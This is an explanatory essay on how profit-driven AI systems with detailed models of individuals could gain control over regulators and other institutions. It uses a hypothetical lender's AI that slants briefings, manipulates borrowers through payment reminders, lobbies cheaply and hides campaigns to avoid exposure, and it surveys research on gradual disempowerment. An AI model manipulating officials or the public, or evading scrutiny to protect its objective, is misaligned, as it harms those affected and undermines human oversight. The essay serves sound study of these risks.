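# How AI systems with detailed models of people and narrow objectives could gain control over institutions

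## What it would mean for a commercial AI system to control an institution

AI safety is the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. One disputed idea in the field is that an ordinary commercial AI system could come to steer a political party, a regulator or a government, even though nobody at the company using it wanted that. The system would be capable, able to predict individual people, and given a business target such as profit or the time customers spend on the company's service.

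Suppose a consumer lender uses one AI system to run both its sales and its public affairs. The system talks to several million borrowers, sets their offers and writes their late-payment reminders. It also drafts the lender's letters to the financial regulator, briefs its lobbyists and reads whatever the regulator's officials publish. It has access to the lender's staff email. The lender's managers have given it a single objective, to raise profit. The regulator then proposes a cap on interest rates. If the regulator's staff conclude that the cap is right, can they still adopt it?

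A *person model* is whatever a system has stored or learned that lets it predict how a particular person will think, choose or respond. For example, a lender's system has a person model if it can predict that a certain borrower will take a larger loan if the offer arrives the day after payday, or that a certain official will give more weight to an objection from a charity than to the same objection from a bank. A list of the borrower's address, income and debts is not enough on its own. A person model doesn't have to be something people can open and read, since part of it may be in stored notes and part in what the system learned about people during training.

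A *narrow objective* is a goal that counts only one measurable thing, such as profit, sales or time spent. Such a goal can still be ambitious, and pursuing it doesn't require hostility. The lender's system would work against a regulator's cap on interest only because the cap lowers its score. Real companies also limit what their systems may do, but these limits don't add a second goal. A rule against lying to officials prohibits some actions, but profit is still the only thing the system tries to raise.

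An *institution* is an organisation or set of rules that makes binding or widely followed decisions, such as a political party, regulator, court, legislature, large firm or news system. The lender is therefore an institution, and its managers could lose the ability to overrule the AI system well before any public body did.

### Influence and control

*Influence* means changing the chance that a person or institution decides a certain way. *Control* is influence so strong that the institution can no longer reliably decide against the system's objective.

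Suppose the regulator would have a 60% chance of adopting the cap if the lender's system did nothing. The system then lowers that chance to 50% by writing better arguments, timing its letters well and finding a sympathetic economist. This is influence of 10 percentage points (pp), which human lobbyists also sell. If the system controlled the regulator, the chance would stay near zero even if staff gathered strong new evidence that high rates ruin borrowers and a new director arrived who had promised a cap. The same would be true of any other measure that cut deeply into the lender's profit.

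A single decision is therefore weak evidence of control. A regulator that drops the cap may have changed its mind because it heard a good argument, as regulators should. To find out whether the lender's system controls the regulator, an observer would have to know what the regulator would have done if the evidence had pointed the other way, and would want to check this over many decisions.

Much of the writing on AI and "loss of control" never defines control at all, according to Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define it from the side of whoever has it, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account this takes four things, which are easy to picture at the regulator:

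- It must be able to set goals and to change them, so its board has to be able to meet, agree that it wants a cap, and drop the idea later if the cap works badly.
- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Officials have to learn what borrowers really pay, choose a response and make lenders comply.
- It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, a condition that Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. Ten lawyers may not be enough against a system that can file a thousand objections overnight.
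- The goals of its parts must fit its own goals well enough. An enforcement team that hopes to work for the lender next year is a weak point.

The list is useful because an AI system can gain control of an institution if any one item fails. If all the regulator's figures on lending came from the lender's system, that system could control the regulator's decisions without anyone having to persuade its officials.

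Chin and colleagues also insist that control comes in degrees, and that a claim about control has to specify who has it and at what level. The regulator might lose control over interest rates but keep it over fraud, and the legislature above it might still be able to replace its board. Evidence that an AI controls what this agency decides about loans therefore does not establish the much larger claim that the AI controls the government.

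They also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If machine-written complaints swamped the regulator until it could no longer make decisions, the regulator would have lost control in their sense. But the lender's system would not have control in the sense defined above unless the paralysis reliably protected the lender's profit. It might do so if there were no cap yet, but it would hurt profit if the lender needed a licence approved.

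### Three ways a sales system could affect politics

In the simplest case, managers instruct the system to stop the cap, and it tries to do so using what it knows about officials and borrowers. This is lobbying with a stronger tool. A person wanted the political result and gave an instruction that investigators can look for.

The system might also turn to politics without being asked. Suppose nobody has mentioned the cap to it, but while forecasting next year's profit it finds that a cap would reduce the figure. It also recognizes that it can already make a cap less likely, because it writes the briefings and can predict which officials are wavering, so it slants the briefings against a cap. This is *instrumental influence*, meaning influence that a system seeks because it helps with another goal. Whether capable systems would behave like this without instructions is among the most contested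 parts of the argument.

In the remaining case, *side-effect influence*, the system changes politics without any political aim or plan. For example, the system tries thousands of wordings for its late-payment reminders and keeps the ones that bring in money. Suppose borrowers pay sooner and stay with the lender when a message blames their fees on government rules. The system then sends more such messages. After two years, several million people have read every month that the regulator makes their loans expensive, and candidates who promise to weaken the regulator start to do better. Nothing in the system represents an election, and an engineer who read all its plans would find only effective payment reminders.

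These differences affect how the outcome can be detected or prevented. A ban on political instructions would deal with the managers but not the other cases. Inspecting the system's reasoning might expose the tilted briefings, if the reasoning is legible and honest. Detecting the effect of the reminders would require measurement, such as comparing borrowers who received them with borrowers who did not.

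Influence that arises as a side effect is also further from control, because it can work in any direction. Borrowers angered by the reminders could just as well vote for a stricter cap. To amount to control, the side effects would have to consistently favor profit. That could happen if the system's own testing discarded the messages that later cost money, but it would have to detect losses that arrive years later through an election.

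In practice the cases can overlap. A manager who notices that the reminders are hurting the regulator and leaves them running has begun to direct the system, even without giving it new instructions.

### What assistants know about people in late 2026

The lender is hypothetical, but some of its components are already on the market. The most widely used are in AI assistants, the general-purpose chat programs that answer questions and carry out tasks.

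More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026). Google's assistant, Gemini, passed a billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine, also has more than a billion monthly users, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. The OpenAI and Google totals can't be compared directly because OpenAI counts users by the week and Google by the month. The research firm Comscore measured both assistants the same way in the United States, and estimated that ChatGPT received 50% of prompts across seven assistants in June 2026 and Gemini 30%, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Comscore gave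 no margins of error.

These products keep a good deal of information about each user. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, stored files and linked accounts such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan, region and settings. The newer version of memory continually updates a summary of the information about the user that it treats as relevant. Users can read and correct this summary or switch memory off, but the summary does not include everything ChatGPT may use. Google says it wants Gemini to be "the most personal, proactive, and powerful assistant", and the app can already carry out actions in more than 40 other apps.

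Records like these are raw material for a person model. How accurately a system can predict someone from them is a separate matter.

Advertising has quickly brought a commercial score into the same products. In November 2024, Microsoft's Copilot already carried advertisements. OpenAI had said it was not interested in putting them into ChatGPT, but Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* advised readers to take this "with a pinch of salt". OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on February 9, 2026. In less than 200 days they were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and OpenAI was extending the service to 89 countries.

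A language model helps select the advertisements shown in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how the model interprets what the user wants over several turns of a conversation, after which the system runs an auction among advertisers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the choice depends on expected relevance and outcomes and on advertisers' bids. For users who have personalisation switched on, it also depends on past chats, memory and earlier reactions to advertisements. *Personalisation* means fitting a message or action to the information the system has about the person who receives it. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI asks users to opt in before personalisation begins. For those who decline, the advertisements are based on the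 current topic, rough location and type of device. PPC Land reports that OpenAI's privacy policy also allows advertisers to send the company data on purchases, which could show whether an advertisement led to a sale.

Google has moved more slowly with Gemini. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not mention advertising in the Gemini app in its October results, Rijo notes. But *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, is now hiring an engineering director to build advertising for the app. The job listing describes using context from several messages to match people with advertisements. Google has also clarified that it may personalise advertisements with information people share by linking Gmail, Drive or Photos to its AI services, though not by default, according to Slashdot's *Google Says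 Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026).

OpenAI's advertising still differs from the lender's system in several ways. OpenAI says that advertisements run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers and do not influence those answers. Advertisers never see a user's chats. OpenAI accepts no political advertising, places no advertisements next to conversations about politics or health, and states that it does not optimise for time spent. A system that picks an advertisement to go under an answer also does not write to regulators. The closest equivalent to the lender's sales arm is the Sponsored Agent, which OpenAI began testing in September 2026. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that a user who clicks on an advertisement can then talk with an AI agent that the business sponsors. Financial firms may be eligible to advertise if they meet OpenAI's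 criteria, so a real lender could take part in this market.

Most of these barriers are company policies, and OpenAI went from having no interest in advertising to running its first ad test in about fifteen months. The barriers are good evidence of how ChatGPT works today, but weaker evidence of how it or a competitor will work in five years.

### Where the idea comes from

No single text sets out the whole account. Around 2020 some writers on AI risk began to treat persuasion as a separate danger from the older fear of a machine seizing power outright. They expected gradual improvement in existing tools, such as message testing in political campaigns and news feeds ranked by algorithms. By 2021 the discussion had turned to assistants and companions that a person might talk to for months. Writers reasoned that persuaders had always been short of time with each individual. They also considered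 that a company might train a system on customer approval and unintentionally get one that tells people what they want to hear, or that companies might use their chatbots to turn the public against unwelcome regulation. Estimates of the danger were cautious, and one rough guess put it at about a tenth of the danger from AI systems pursuing aims their makers never wanted. In 2025 Kulveit and colleagues shifted attention to institutions with *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Chin and colleagues then argued in 2026 that people can lose some control to systems far below superhuman ability. That same year the largest assistant gained advertisers, which provided a working business model for a scenario that the early writers had placed in the future.

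### The five questions

People who accept every definition above still disagree about how likely the lender's story is. Their dispute turns on five questions:

1. How well can an AI system predict what one particular person will think, choose or do?
2. Does knowing a person make the system much better at influencing that person, or would a good general message do nearly as well?
3. Would a system with a purely commercial objective affect politics when nobody had asked it to?
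4. How could influence over many separate people add up to control over an institution that has rules, rivals and staff of its own?
5. If a system did gain such control, could people take it back?

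## The case that a profit objective and knowledge of people are enough

In *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, an essay published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Eisenpress (2024) argued that an open-ended goal such as "increase sales" is enough to put AI systems on a path to power. Power makes almost any goal easier to reach, so a system that keeps trying to raise one number will do better with more of it. The argument doesn't require machines to have feelings or a grudge against people.

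Eisenpress didn't work this out in detail for a single firm. Other writers have supplied the missing parts, mostly in work on other subjects, such as social media or deception. Applied together to the lender, their arguments make the strongest case that its system could end up controlling the regulator with only a profit objective and good models of people.

### Learning what changes people's behaviour

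The system starts by learning how individual people respond. The algorithms that choose what appears in a social media feed already do this, learning a little more about a user from every click or swipe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued for years that such algorithms also change the people they learn about. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that the way to get the most clicks is to send a chain of content that turns a user "into somebody else who is more susceptible to clicking" on whatever comes next, rather than to send people things they already like. In his Reith Lectures for the BBC, which the New Statesman reported, he said that the algorithms raise their own reward "by making the user more predictable", and that people with more extreme preferences are easier to predict.

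In a hypothetical example, a feed shows a woman with moderate views 100 items a day, and she clicks on 50 of them. If she became a committed partisan, the algorithm could predict her tastes better and she would click on 80. Changing her takes two months of angrier material, during which she clicks on only 40 items a day. The algorithm loses about 600 clicks in that time and gains about 9,000 over the rest of the year. An algorithm scored on clicks over the whole year therefore does better by changing her, even though nobody told it to and its score doesn't depend on which party she joins. One scored only on the next click would do worse by showing her the angrier material.

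Russell told the World Economic Forum that this mechanism holds "at least according to the mathematical models that we've built", and that social media companies have the data needed to check it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023), a survey of how AI systems persuade people, describes the same worry but notes that it remains unclear whether this is really happening. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has shown that it operates on real platforms in the way Russell describes.

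The lender's system has more options than a feed, which can only choose from what other people have posted. The system writes its own messages, so it can draft many versions and send the one it predicts will work best on a particular borrower. Burtell and Woodside compare this to having a team of speechwriters and picking the best speech. The comparison would also apply to a letter to one official.

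### From customers to rules

Rules, officials and public opinion affect profit, so a system with a profit objective has a reason to influence them. It can influence a regulator because the people who work there read letters, hold meetings and change their minds. Preventing an interest-rate cap is therefore one more way for the system to increase profit.

An AI system could gain control over institutions without anyone giving it a political goal. Russell (2022) wrote in *If We Succeed* that people would lose control because of fixed objectives they had inserted themselves, with "no need to posit some form of emergent consciousness" that has its own aims. He blames the gap between what people ask for and what they mean. Someone who sends a friend for coffee doesn't mean that nothing else in the universe matters, and the friend knows this. Likewise, a manager who tells a human sales director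 to raise profit assumes that the director won't try to control the regulator. A fixed objective given to an AI system leaves out such assumptions unless someone writes them in.

An AI system pursuing profit could also change public opinion. Burtell and Woodside suggest that AI systems with a reason to do so could persuade people of whatever beliefs make them "more predictable or profitable consumers". Some of these beliefs are also political. A borrower who thinks that constant debt is normal, and that rules on lending only make loans more expensive, will probably borrow more and is also less likely to support such rules. A lender's system could spread these beliefs purely to sell more loans, and any political change would be a side effect.

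Burtell and Woodside make this claim conditionally, and they warn against assuming that anyone can control an idea once it spreads. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism, but its readers demanded safer food. A campaign to make borrowers relaxed about debt could also have unintended effects. For instance, many of them could default and blame the lender.

To act against the cap deliberately, a system must be able to recognize how the cap affects profit, take actions that reach the regulator, and value gains that arrive years later. The lender's managers have already given it access, because it writes to officials as part of its job. Experiments would need to test whether real systems with commercial goals use such access politically, and neither Russell nor Eisenpress provides data from real firms that answers this.

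### Making tailored pressure cheap

In January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, John Nay of Stanford University tested whether a language model could do a lobbyist's routine work (*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, 2023). He gave an OpenAI model summaries of bills in the US Congress and companies' descriptions of their own business, and asked whether each bill was relevant to the company. The model was right for 75.1% of the 485 pairs, only slightly better than the 70.9% it would have scored by always answering "not relevant". But OpenAI's previous model scored only 52.2%. Nay expected further improvement, and today's models are far more capable than either.

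The model also wrote letters to the sponsors of the bills it judged relevant. Under one bill, the government would have negotiated the prices of drugs bought through Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. Writing for Alkermes, a drug company, the model praised the bill and its price negotiations, which a drug company's lobbyist would not normally do. Nay then added to the instructions that the company wanted to maximise profit and that the letter should present its proposals as serving broader aims. In the new letter, the model still praised the bill but asked that negotiators take into account what companies spend on research, manufacturing and marketing, and described this as a matter of fairness.

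Nay's experiment shows that software could already write plausible lobbying letters almost four years ago. Nay supplied both the profit motive and the instruction to hide it, so the experiment does not show that a model would turn to politics by itself. Nay was more concerned that companies would next reduce human checking of what their systems send to agencies and legislators, because automation cuts costs and lets a lobbying campaign react faster.

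Nay's model had no information about the politicians it wrote to. Lobbyists' pay is some evidence that such information is valuable. *The Market for Political Influence*, an economics paper, cites research showing that former officials who become lobbyists earn substantially more than other lobbyists, and that the extra pay disappears when the politicians they are connected to leave office. Clients are evidently paying for a connection to a particular politician, and not only for general skill. Part of that connection is knowledge of how the politician thinks, which a person model could supply, but part is probably friendship, trust or a willingness to return calls, which a lender's database can't provide.

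### How the institution comes to rely on the system

So far the system is effective but works from outside institutions. Eisenpress expects competition to bring such systems inside, because companies will have to adopt AI managers or lose business to rivals that do. Political parties already use AI to target voters, and Eisenpress expects them to use it for policy platforms and the choice of candidates too, because the parties that use it well will win elections.

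Habit may also help an AI system gain control. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) warn in *AI Deception* of enfeeblement, in which people gradually hand over more decisions to systems that agree with them and rarely bring bad news. They cite an experiment with chess advisers in which people followed the advice of a confident but untrustworthy AI even when they also had advice from a trustworthy one. Similarly, a lender's manager who hears every Monday that the plan is going well may stop asking to see the letters.

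Regulators are under pressure because they lack staff and information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article about AI and regulatory capture, cites a severe shortage of US federal staff with AI expertise, partly because government pay isn't competitive. It also cites research on how industries influence regulators by giving them information through biased advisers. A regulator with too few analysts may welcome a lender that promptly sends clean figures and answers questions at any hour, and could end up depending entirely on those figures.

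Park and colleagues point out that wealthy people and companies have long protected their position by giving politicians selective information, paying for misleading research and manipulating the legal system. If AI systems effectively controlled most resources, they could fund the same methods, and the humans officially in charge could become "mere figureheads". This scenario assumes that AI already directs most of the spending in an economy, while the lender's system directs the budget of one firm. Park and colleagues therefore show what such a budget could buy, but not how one firm's system would get control of a regulator.

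Nobody in this account decides to hand over power. In the lender's case, the steps might look like this:

- In the first year the system drafts letters to the regulator and a lawyer reads every one. The letters are good, so by the second year the lawyer reads one in twenty.
- The regulator agrees to take its lending figures directly from the system, which saves it from hiring six analysts.
- A rival lender lets its own system set the lobbying budget, and it wins an exemption. The lender's board gives its system the same freedom.
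- The regulator's new director asks for an independent study of the cap. No one on the staff has the data or the time, so the staff ask the lender for help.

A sensible person could defend every one of these choices. Eisenpress says the path has no single dramatic moment, and compares it with how elected leaders such as Hitler and Putin removed checks on their power bit by bit. The comparison supports the claim that takeovers can be gradual, but it is weaker evidence that they can happen without anyone intending them, because both men sought power and their opponents could see it. Nay describes a "slow drift" in which uncoordinated AI lobbying nudges policy away from what people would have chosen, with no power-seeker or strongly goal-directed system behind it. Russell likewise worries that people will keep designing systems to be a little more helpful than is good for them, and calls this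 slope "very slippery indeed".

A drift leads to control, however, only if something keeps pushing policy toward the lender's profit. In this account the profit objective does that.

### When a political campaign pays

A system that maximises profit has reason to act against a rule when

*change in probability × value of the outcome > cost of acting.*

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose the cap would cost the lender $300 million a year for five years. Stopping it would then be worth $1.5 billion, without discounting future years. The system estimates that a $5 million campaign would lower the cap's chance of adoption from 60% to 58%. Two percentage points of $1.5 billion is $30 million, so the campaign has an expected net gain of $25 million, even though the cap will probably still be adopted.

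Under the same formula, a rule is worth fighting only if the profit it threatens is at least the cost of the campaign divided by the change in probability the campaign brings about. If $5 million changes the probability by 2 percentage points, the rule must threaten at least $250 million of profit. Better models of people can lower that threshold. If the system can tell which three officials are undecided and what worries each of them, the same money may change the odds by more. The system can also save money by not trying to persuade officials whose minds are made up.

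| Illustrative campaign | Cost | Change in probability | Smallest rule worth fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| General campaign | $5 million | 2 pp | $250 million |
| Same budget, better person models | $5 million | 4 pp | $125 million |
| Same effect, AI does most of the work | $500,000 | 2 pp | $25 million |
| Better person models and AI labour | $500,000 | 4 pp | $12.5 million |

An interest-rate cap would attract lobbyists even without the system. With $12.5 million at stake, the system would also have reason to try to influence the wording of a disclosure form, the deadline for answering complaints, or who sits on an advisory panel. A regulator makes many more decisions of this size, and far fewer journalists and campaigners follow them.

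Real lobbying costs about as much as the campaign in the table's first row. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, studied 538 energy policies that came before the US Congress in 2007 and 2008, when energy firms and their associations spent about $608 million on lobbying. Kang estimated that one group lobbying alone would have to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of enactment by 1.2 percentage points, or at least $2.5 million per point. The average policy was worth over $500 million to a group, so lobbying earned average returns of 137% to 152%.

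Kang found that all this lobbying changed the average policy's chance of enactment by only 0.05 points, partly because opposing groups cancelled out a fifth of one another's direct effects. This is good evidence that political influence can be very profitable without being very strong. A profit-maximising system would therefore have a motive to lobby, but Kang's figures are no reason to expect it to win control.

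Lobbying has had larger effects on individual bills. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill, which passed the House but failed in the Senate, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode calculated in 2019 that this lobbying lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. Firms that expected to lose from the bill also lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain, which fits the lender's position. But each extra dollar bought less, according to a summary by emLab, Meng's research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara. If the same is true for the lender, spending ten times as much would not produce a 20-point change, and the system could not turn influence into control just by spending more.

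The formula also leaves out the cost of being caught. Suppose the $5 million campaign had a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the lender $250 million in fines and lost customers. That adds an expected cost of $25 million, which cancels the gain. Heavy penalties could therefore make a profit-maximising system leave the regulator alone. They would also give it a reason to hide what it does, since halving the chance of exposure would restore $12.5 million of the gain.

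### Companies already lobby for profit

Russell has compared companies to AI systems. In a Financial Times interview republished by the NZ Herald, he said, "Think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system." He said people set it up to maximise profit, "and it has won". In his view, the industry is a machine with human components, and it has outwitted the rest of the human race.

The comparison with companies supports the idea that a narrow objective can defeat wider interests. One objection is that if companies already maximise profit, study officials and pay to change the rules, an AI system that does the same may add little. Economists have treated influence as something firms can buy since at least the 1980s, and democratic governments still pass laws that companies hate. The reply, which rests partly on evidence and partly on assumption, is that an AI system would differ in cost, scale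 and secrecy, and would have no employees who might refuse.

*Cost.* Nay's letters are good evidence that writing has become cheap. But Nay also notes that campaign donations are arguably more influential than any writing task, and AI does not make donations cheaper. Nay expects that cheap lobbying could help nonprofits and individual citizens more than well-funded organisations, and *Agentic Inequality* (2025) makes a similar point about AI agents that draft policy proposals and run campaigns for grassroots groups. So cheap lobbying favours the lender only if the lender gains more from it than its opponents do. Its models of people might give it that advantage, since it has records on millions of borrowers and a consumer group does not. But they would do so only if knowing people makes a message much more persuasive, which researchers have tested with mixed results.

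Burtell and Woodside argue that AI could tailor persuasion to millions of people at once with almost no human involvement. A case from Southern California gives some idea of the effect of volume. In June 2025, the board of the region's air quality agency voted 7–5 against a plan to put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency usually receives only a handful of comments on a proposal, but it had received more than 20,000 opposing this one through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times report from 2026. Insiders told the newspaper that the comments almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the result.

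The board faced other pressure besides the comments. Almost 40 local governments opposed the plan, a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over it, and a court had already struck down a gas ban in Berkeley. It isn't clear how much of the writing AI did. The case shows that software can help a few people look like a crowd, but people ran the campaign, so it isn't an example of a system acting on its own.

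The consultant who took credit for the campaign would not say who paid for it or how much it cost. The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed authors. Five replied, and three of them said they knew nothing about the messages. But hiding who is behind a lobbying effort is an old practice. Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2024) found in *Corporate Climate Lobbying* that firms had recently tried to camouflage their lobbying on climate policy.

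A system with detailed models of people could also hide a campaign in another way, by sending every official and borrower a different message so that no recipient sees the whole campaign. A newspaper can print and criticise a misleading advertisement, but it would struggle to do the same with two million private conversations. However, an AI system can keep a copy of everything it writes, while a lobbyist's conversation over lunch leaves no transcript. The lender's campaign would stay secret only if people outside the firm could not demand those records or did not think to ask for them.

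A large lobbying campaign normally needs lawyers, economists and writers, any of whom might object, resign or talk to a journalist. Software could replace many of them, and experiments suggest it would also be more obedient. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) reports experiments in which people asked human or machine agents to cheat for them. The machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions specific to the task reduced this but usually did not eliminate it.

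These results apply most directly to managers who order something dishonest. Nobody gives such an order in the unintended version of the lender's story, so the experiments support only the claim that the system would be unlikely to object. Even that claim depends on how the developer trained the system. The AI company Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and a passage that Belshaw quotes on the blog Open Thinkering says Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. A developer can therefore at least try to train a system to refuse, as a conscientious employee might. But *Claude's constitution* covers Anthropic's mainline models and says that some specialised ones don't fully fit it, and a lender could buy its system from another company.

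A system can also refuse only what it recognises as wrong. A human clerk who sent two million payment reminders blaming the regulator might eventually wonder how they were affecting the next election. A model that writes each reminder without access to the others would have only a polite message about a late fee to judge.

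## Other accounts of how AI could concentrate power

In the lender example, one company's software has a harmful aim and gains its advantage by predicting people. Most writers who worry about AI and power focus on other dangers. Some expect institutions to gradually become less responsive to ordinary people without anyone directing the change. Others fear a president or company head who uses AI to take over, or an AI that has developed aims nobody gave it. Any of these could leave a regulator unable to cap interest rates, but for different reasons, so a safeguard against one danger may be useless against another.

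### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve ordinary people tolerably well partly because they depend on them. People use some of their power deliberately, when they vote, boycott or strike. They also have power because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and firms need workers and customers. AI could remove that need, and with it a reason for governments and firms to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content even when nobody in charge cares about them.

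Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of output for over a century. People therefore influence the economy both as buyers and as workers. If AI did most of the work more cheaply, wages would shrink and people would have less to spend. Competition would push firms to automate management too, as Eisenpress argued. Firms would also stop training people for jobs they expected AI to take, making those people even less competitive. This could happen without a recession, because output could grow quickly while less and less of it reflected what people want.

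Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar dependence in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, because only people could pass it on. AI systems can also pass on ideas, so a harmful ideology could persist even if it ruined its followers. In government, officials and soldiers can refuse an order, but automated replacements might not. A state with good enough AI might also predict unrest and suppress it before it put pressure on officials. Person models would help the state predict who was likely to organise a protest, but the main argument doesn't depend on them.

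Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy government might not correct a runaway economy, because institutions can also make one another worse. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Government help can also leave people vulnerable in a new way. If the state supports everyone who has lost a wage, they will rely on a state that no longer needs them.

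Every AI system in this account may be doing what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making AI obedient isn't enough, and they write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their proposals include taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, and faster democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because firms and countries would have strong economic reasons to get around them.

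Six years earlier, in *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described something much closer to the lender's story. In his example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can build a predictive model of Bob and search for whatever makes him vote that way. Nobody can search in the same way for what would help Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote, because nobody can quickly measure whether he decided well. Christiano expected AI to widen this gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. He thought companies scored on profit would eventually turn to "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft".

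Christiano's essay already contains both elements of the lender's story, a model of an individual and a profit score that replaces what people really wanted. But its conclusion is about society as a whole. Millions of systems pursuing simple goals collectively defeat attempts at reform, without any single firm's system gaining control, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

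*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) attributes the problem to competition. In Critch's fictional "production web", companies buy management software that reads their accounts, their messages and the relationships among their staff, then recommends more profitable decisions. Managers hand their jobs over to the software, and rival companies have to do the same. The automated companies begin to trade mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to keep up. Critch tells the story three times, varying whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether the banks adapt, but the ending is the same. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Fixing or shutting down one AI system may therefore achieve little, while easing the pressure to compete could change the outcome.

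### The comparison with oil

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on where governments get their revenue. States that get most of their money from oil or minerals often neglect their people, because better schools don't bring in more oil revenue, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect governments that depend on taxes from AI companies to behave the same way. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because AI won't run out and could also replace the officials and soldiers whom an oil state still has to pay.

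They suggest that anyone could check for the curse by looking at national budgets. It is taking hold if other governments begin to rely on AI companies for revenue as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in 2022 in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

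Oil states don't always neglect their citizens. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources, and each had a ruler who had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Research that Drago and Laine cite suggests that the threat of revolt pushes autocrats to spend on welfare, and that this happened in Oman. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would still work against a government with advanced AI, because it could spot nearly all of them early.

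Norway succeeded because it was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. Other cited research found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies beforehand did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, although oil could replace only those countries' tax base, while AI could also replace their workforce. The order of events also matters for policy. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a form of robot tax and urges governments to pass it before they lose their reasons to look after citizens.

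### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought doubts that gradual disempowerment would reach everyone. If AI does all the work, he points out, the income goes to whoever owns the AI, and by default the owners are people. The leaders of powerful states and AI companies would still hold their positions. If their AI systems were truthful, the systems would warn them before they lost control, and a few dozen people should be able to coordinate to prevent that.

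Davidson therefore expects most versions of the story to end with a small elite in charge, unless the AI systems have goals that their developers didn't intend. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-behaved AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. He wrote his notes, which he calls "very rough", after a couple of days with the paper, so the figure shows little more than roughly how he ranks the dangers.

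One possible reply is that people can formally hold power after they have lost the ability to use it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the King doesn't decide how to spend it. This example is of limited help, though, because English kings noticed that they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, also points out that people often delegate without giving up control, since they usually keep some way to change the objectives, the rules or the person in charge.

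Davidson found one version of the argument more convincing than he had expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete for customers who prefer flattery to the truth. People come to see warnings about AI as attacks on their way of life. The AI systems gradually take over more of the economy without seeking power, but they don't quite serve people's interests.

Whether a small elite stays in charge makes little difference to the lender's regulator. Suppose that over fifteen years all lenders automate and borrowers' wages fall. At first, the regulator's analysts would probably fall behind colleagues who use AI assistants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, predicts that this will happen to workers before they compete with AI directly. Later, the regulator lets AI do most of its analysis. By then, the government gets most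 of its revenue from automated firms, including lenders. When the remaining staff propose a cap on interest rates, the finance ministry forecasts that it would reduce tax receipts, and ministers who no longer depend on borrowers drop the proposal.

No system had to slant a briefing or predict what any official would do. If the lender had replaced its system with a harmless one, the cap would still have failed.

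### People who use AI to seize power

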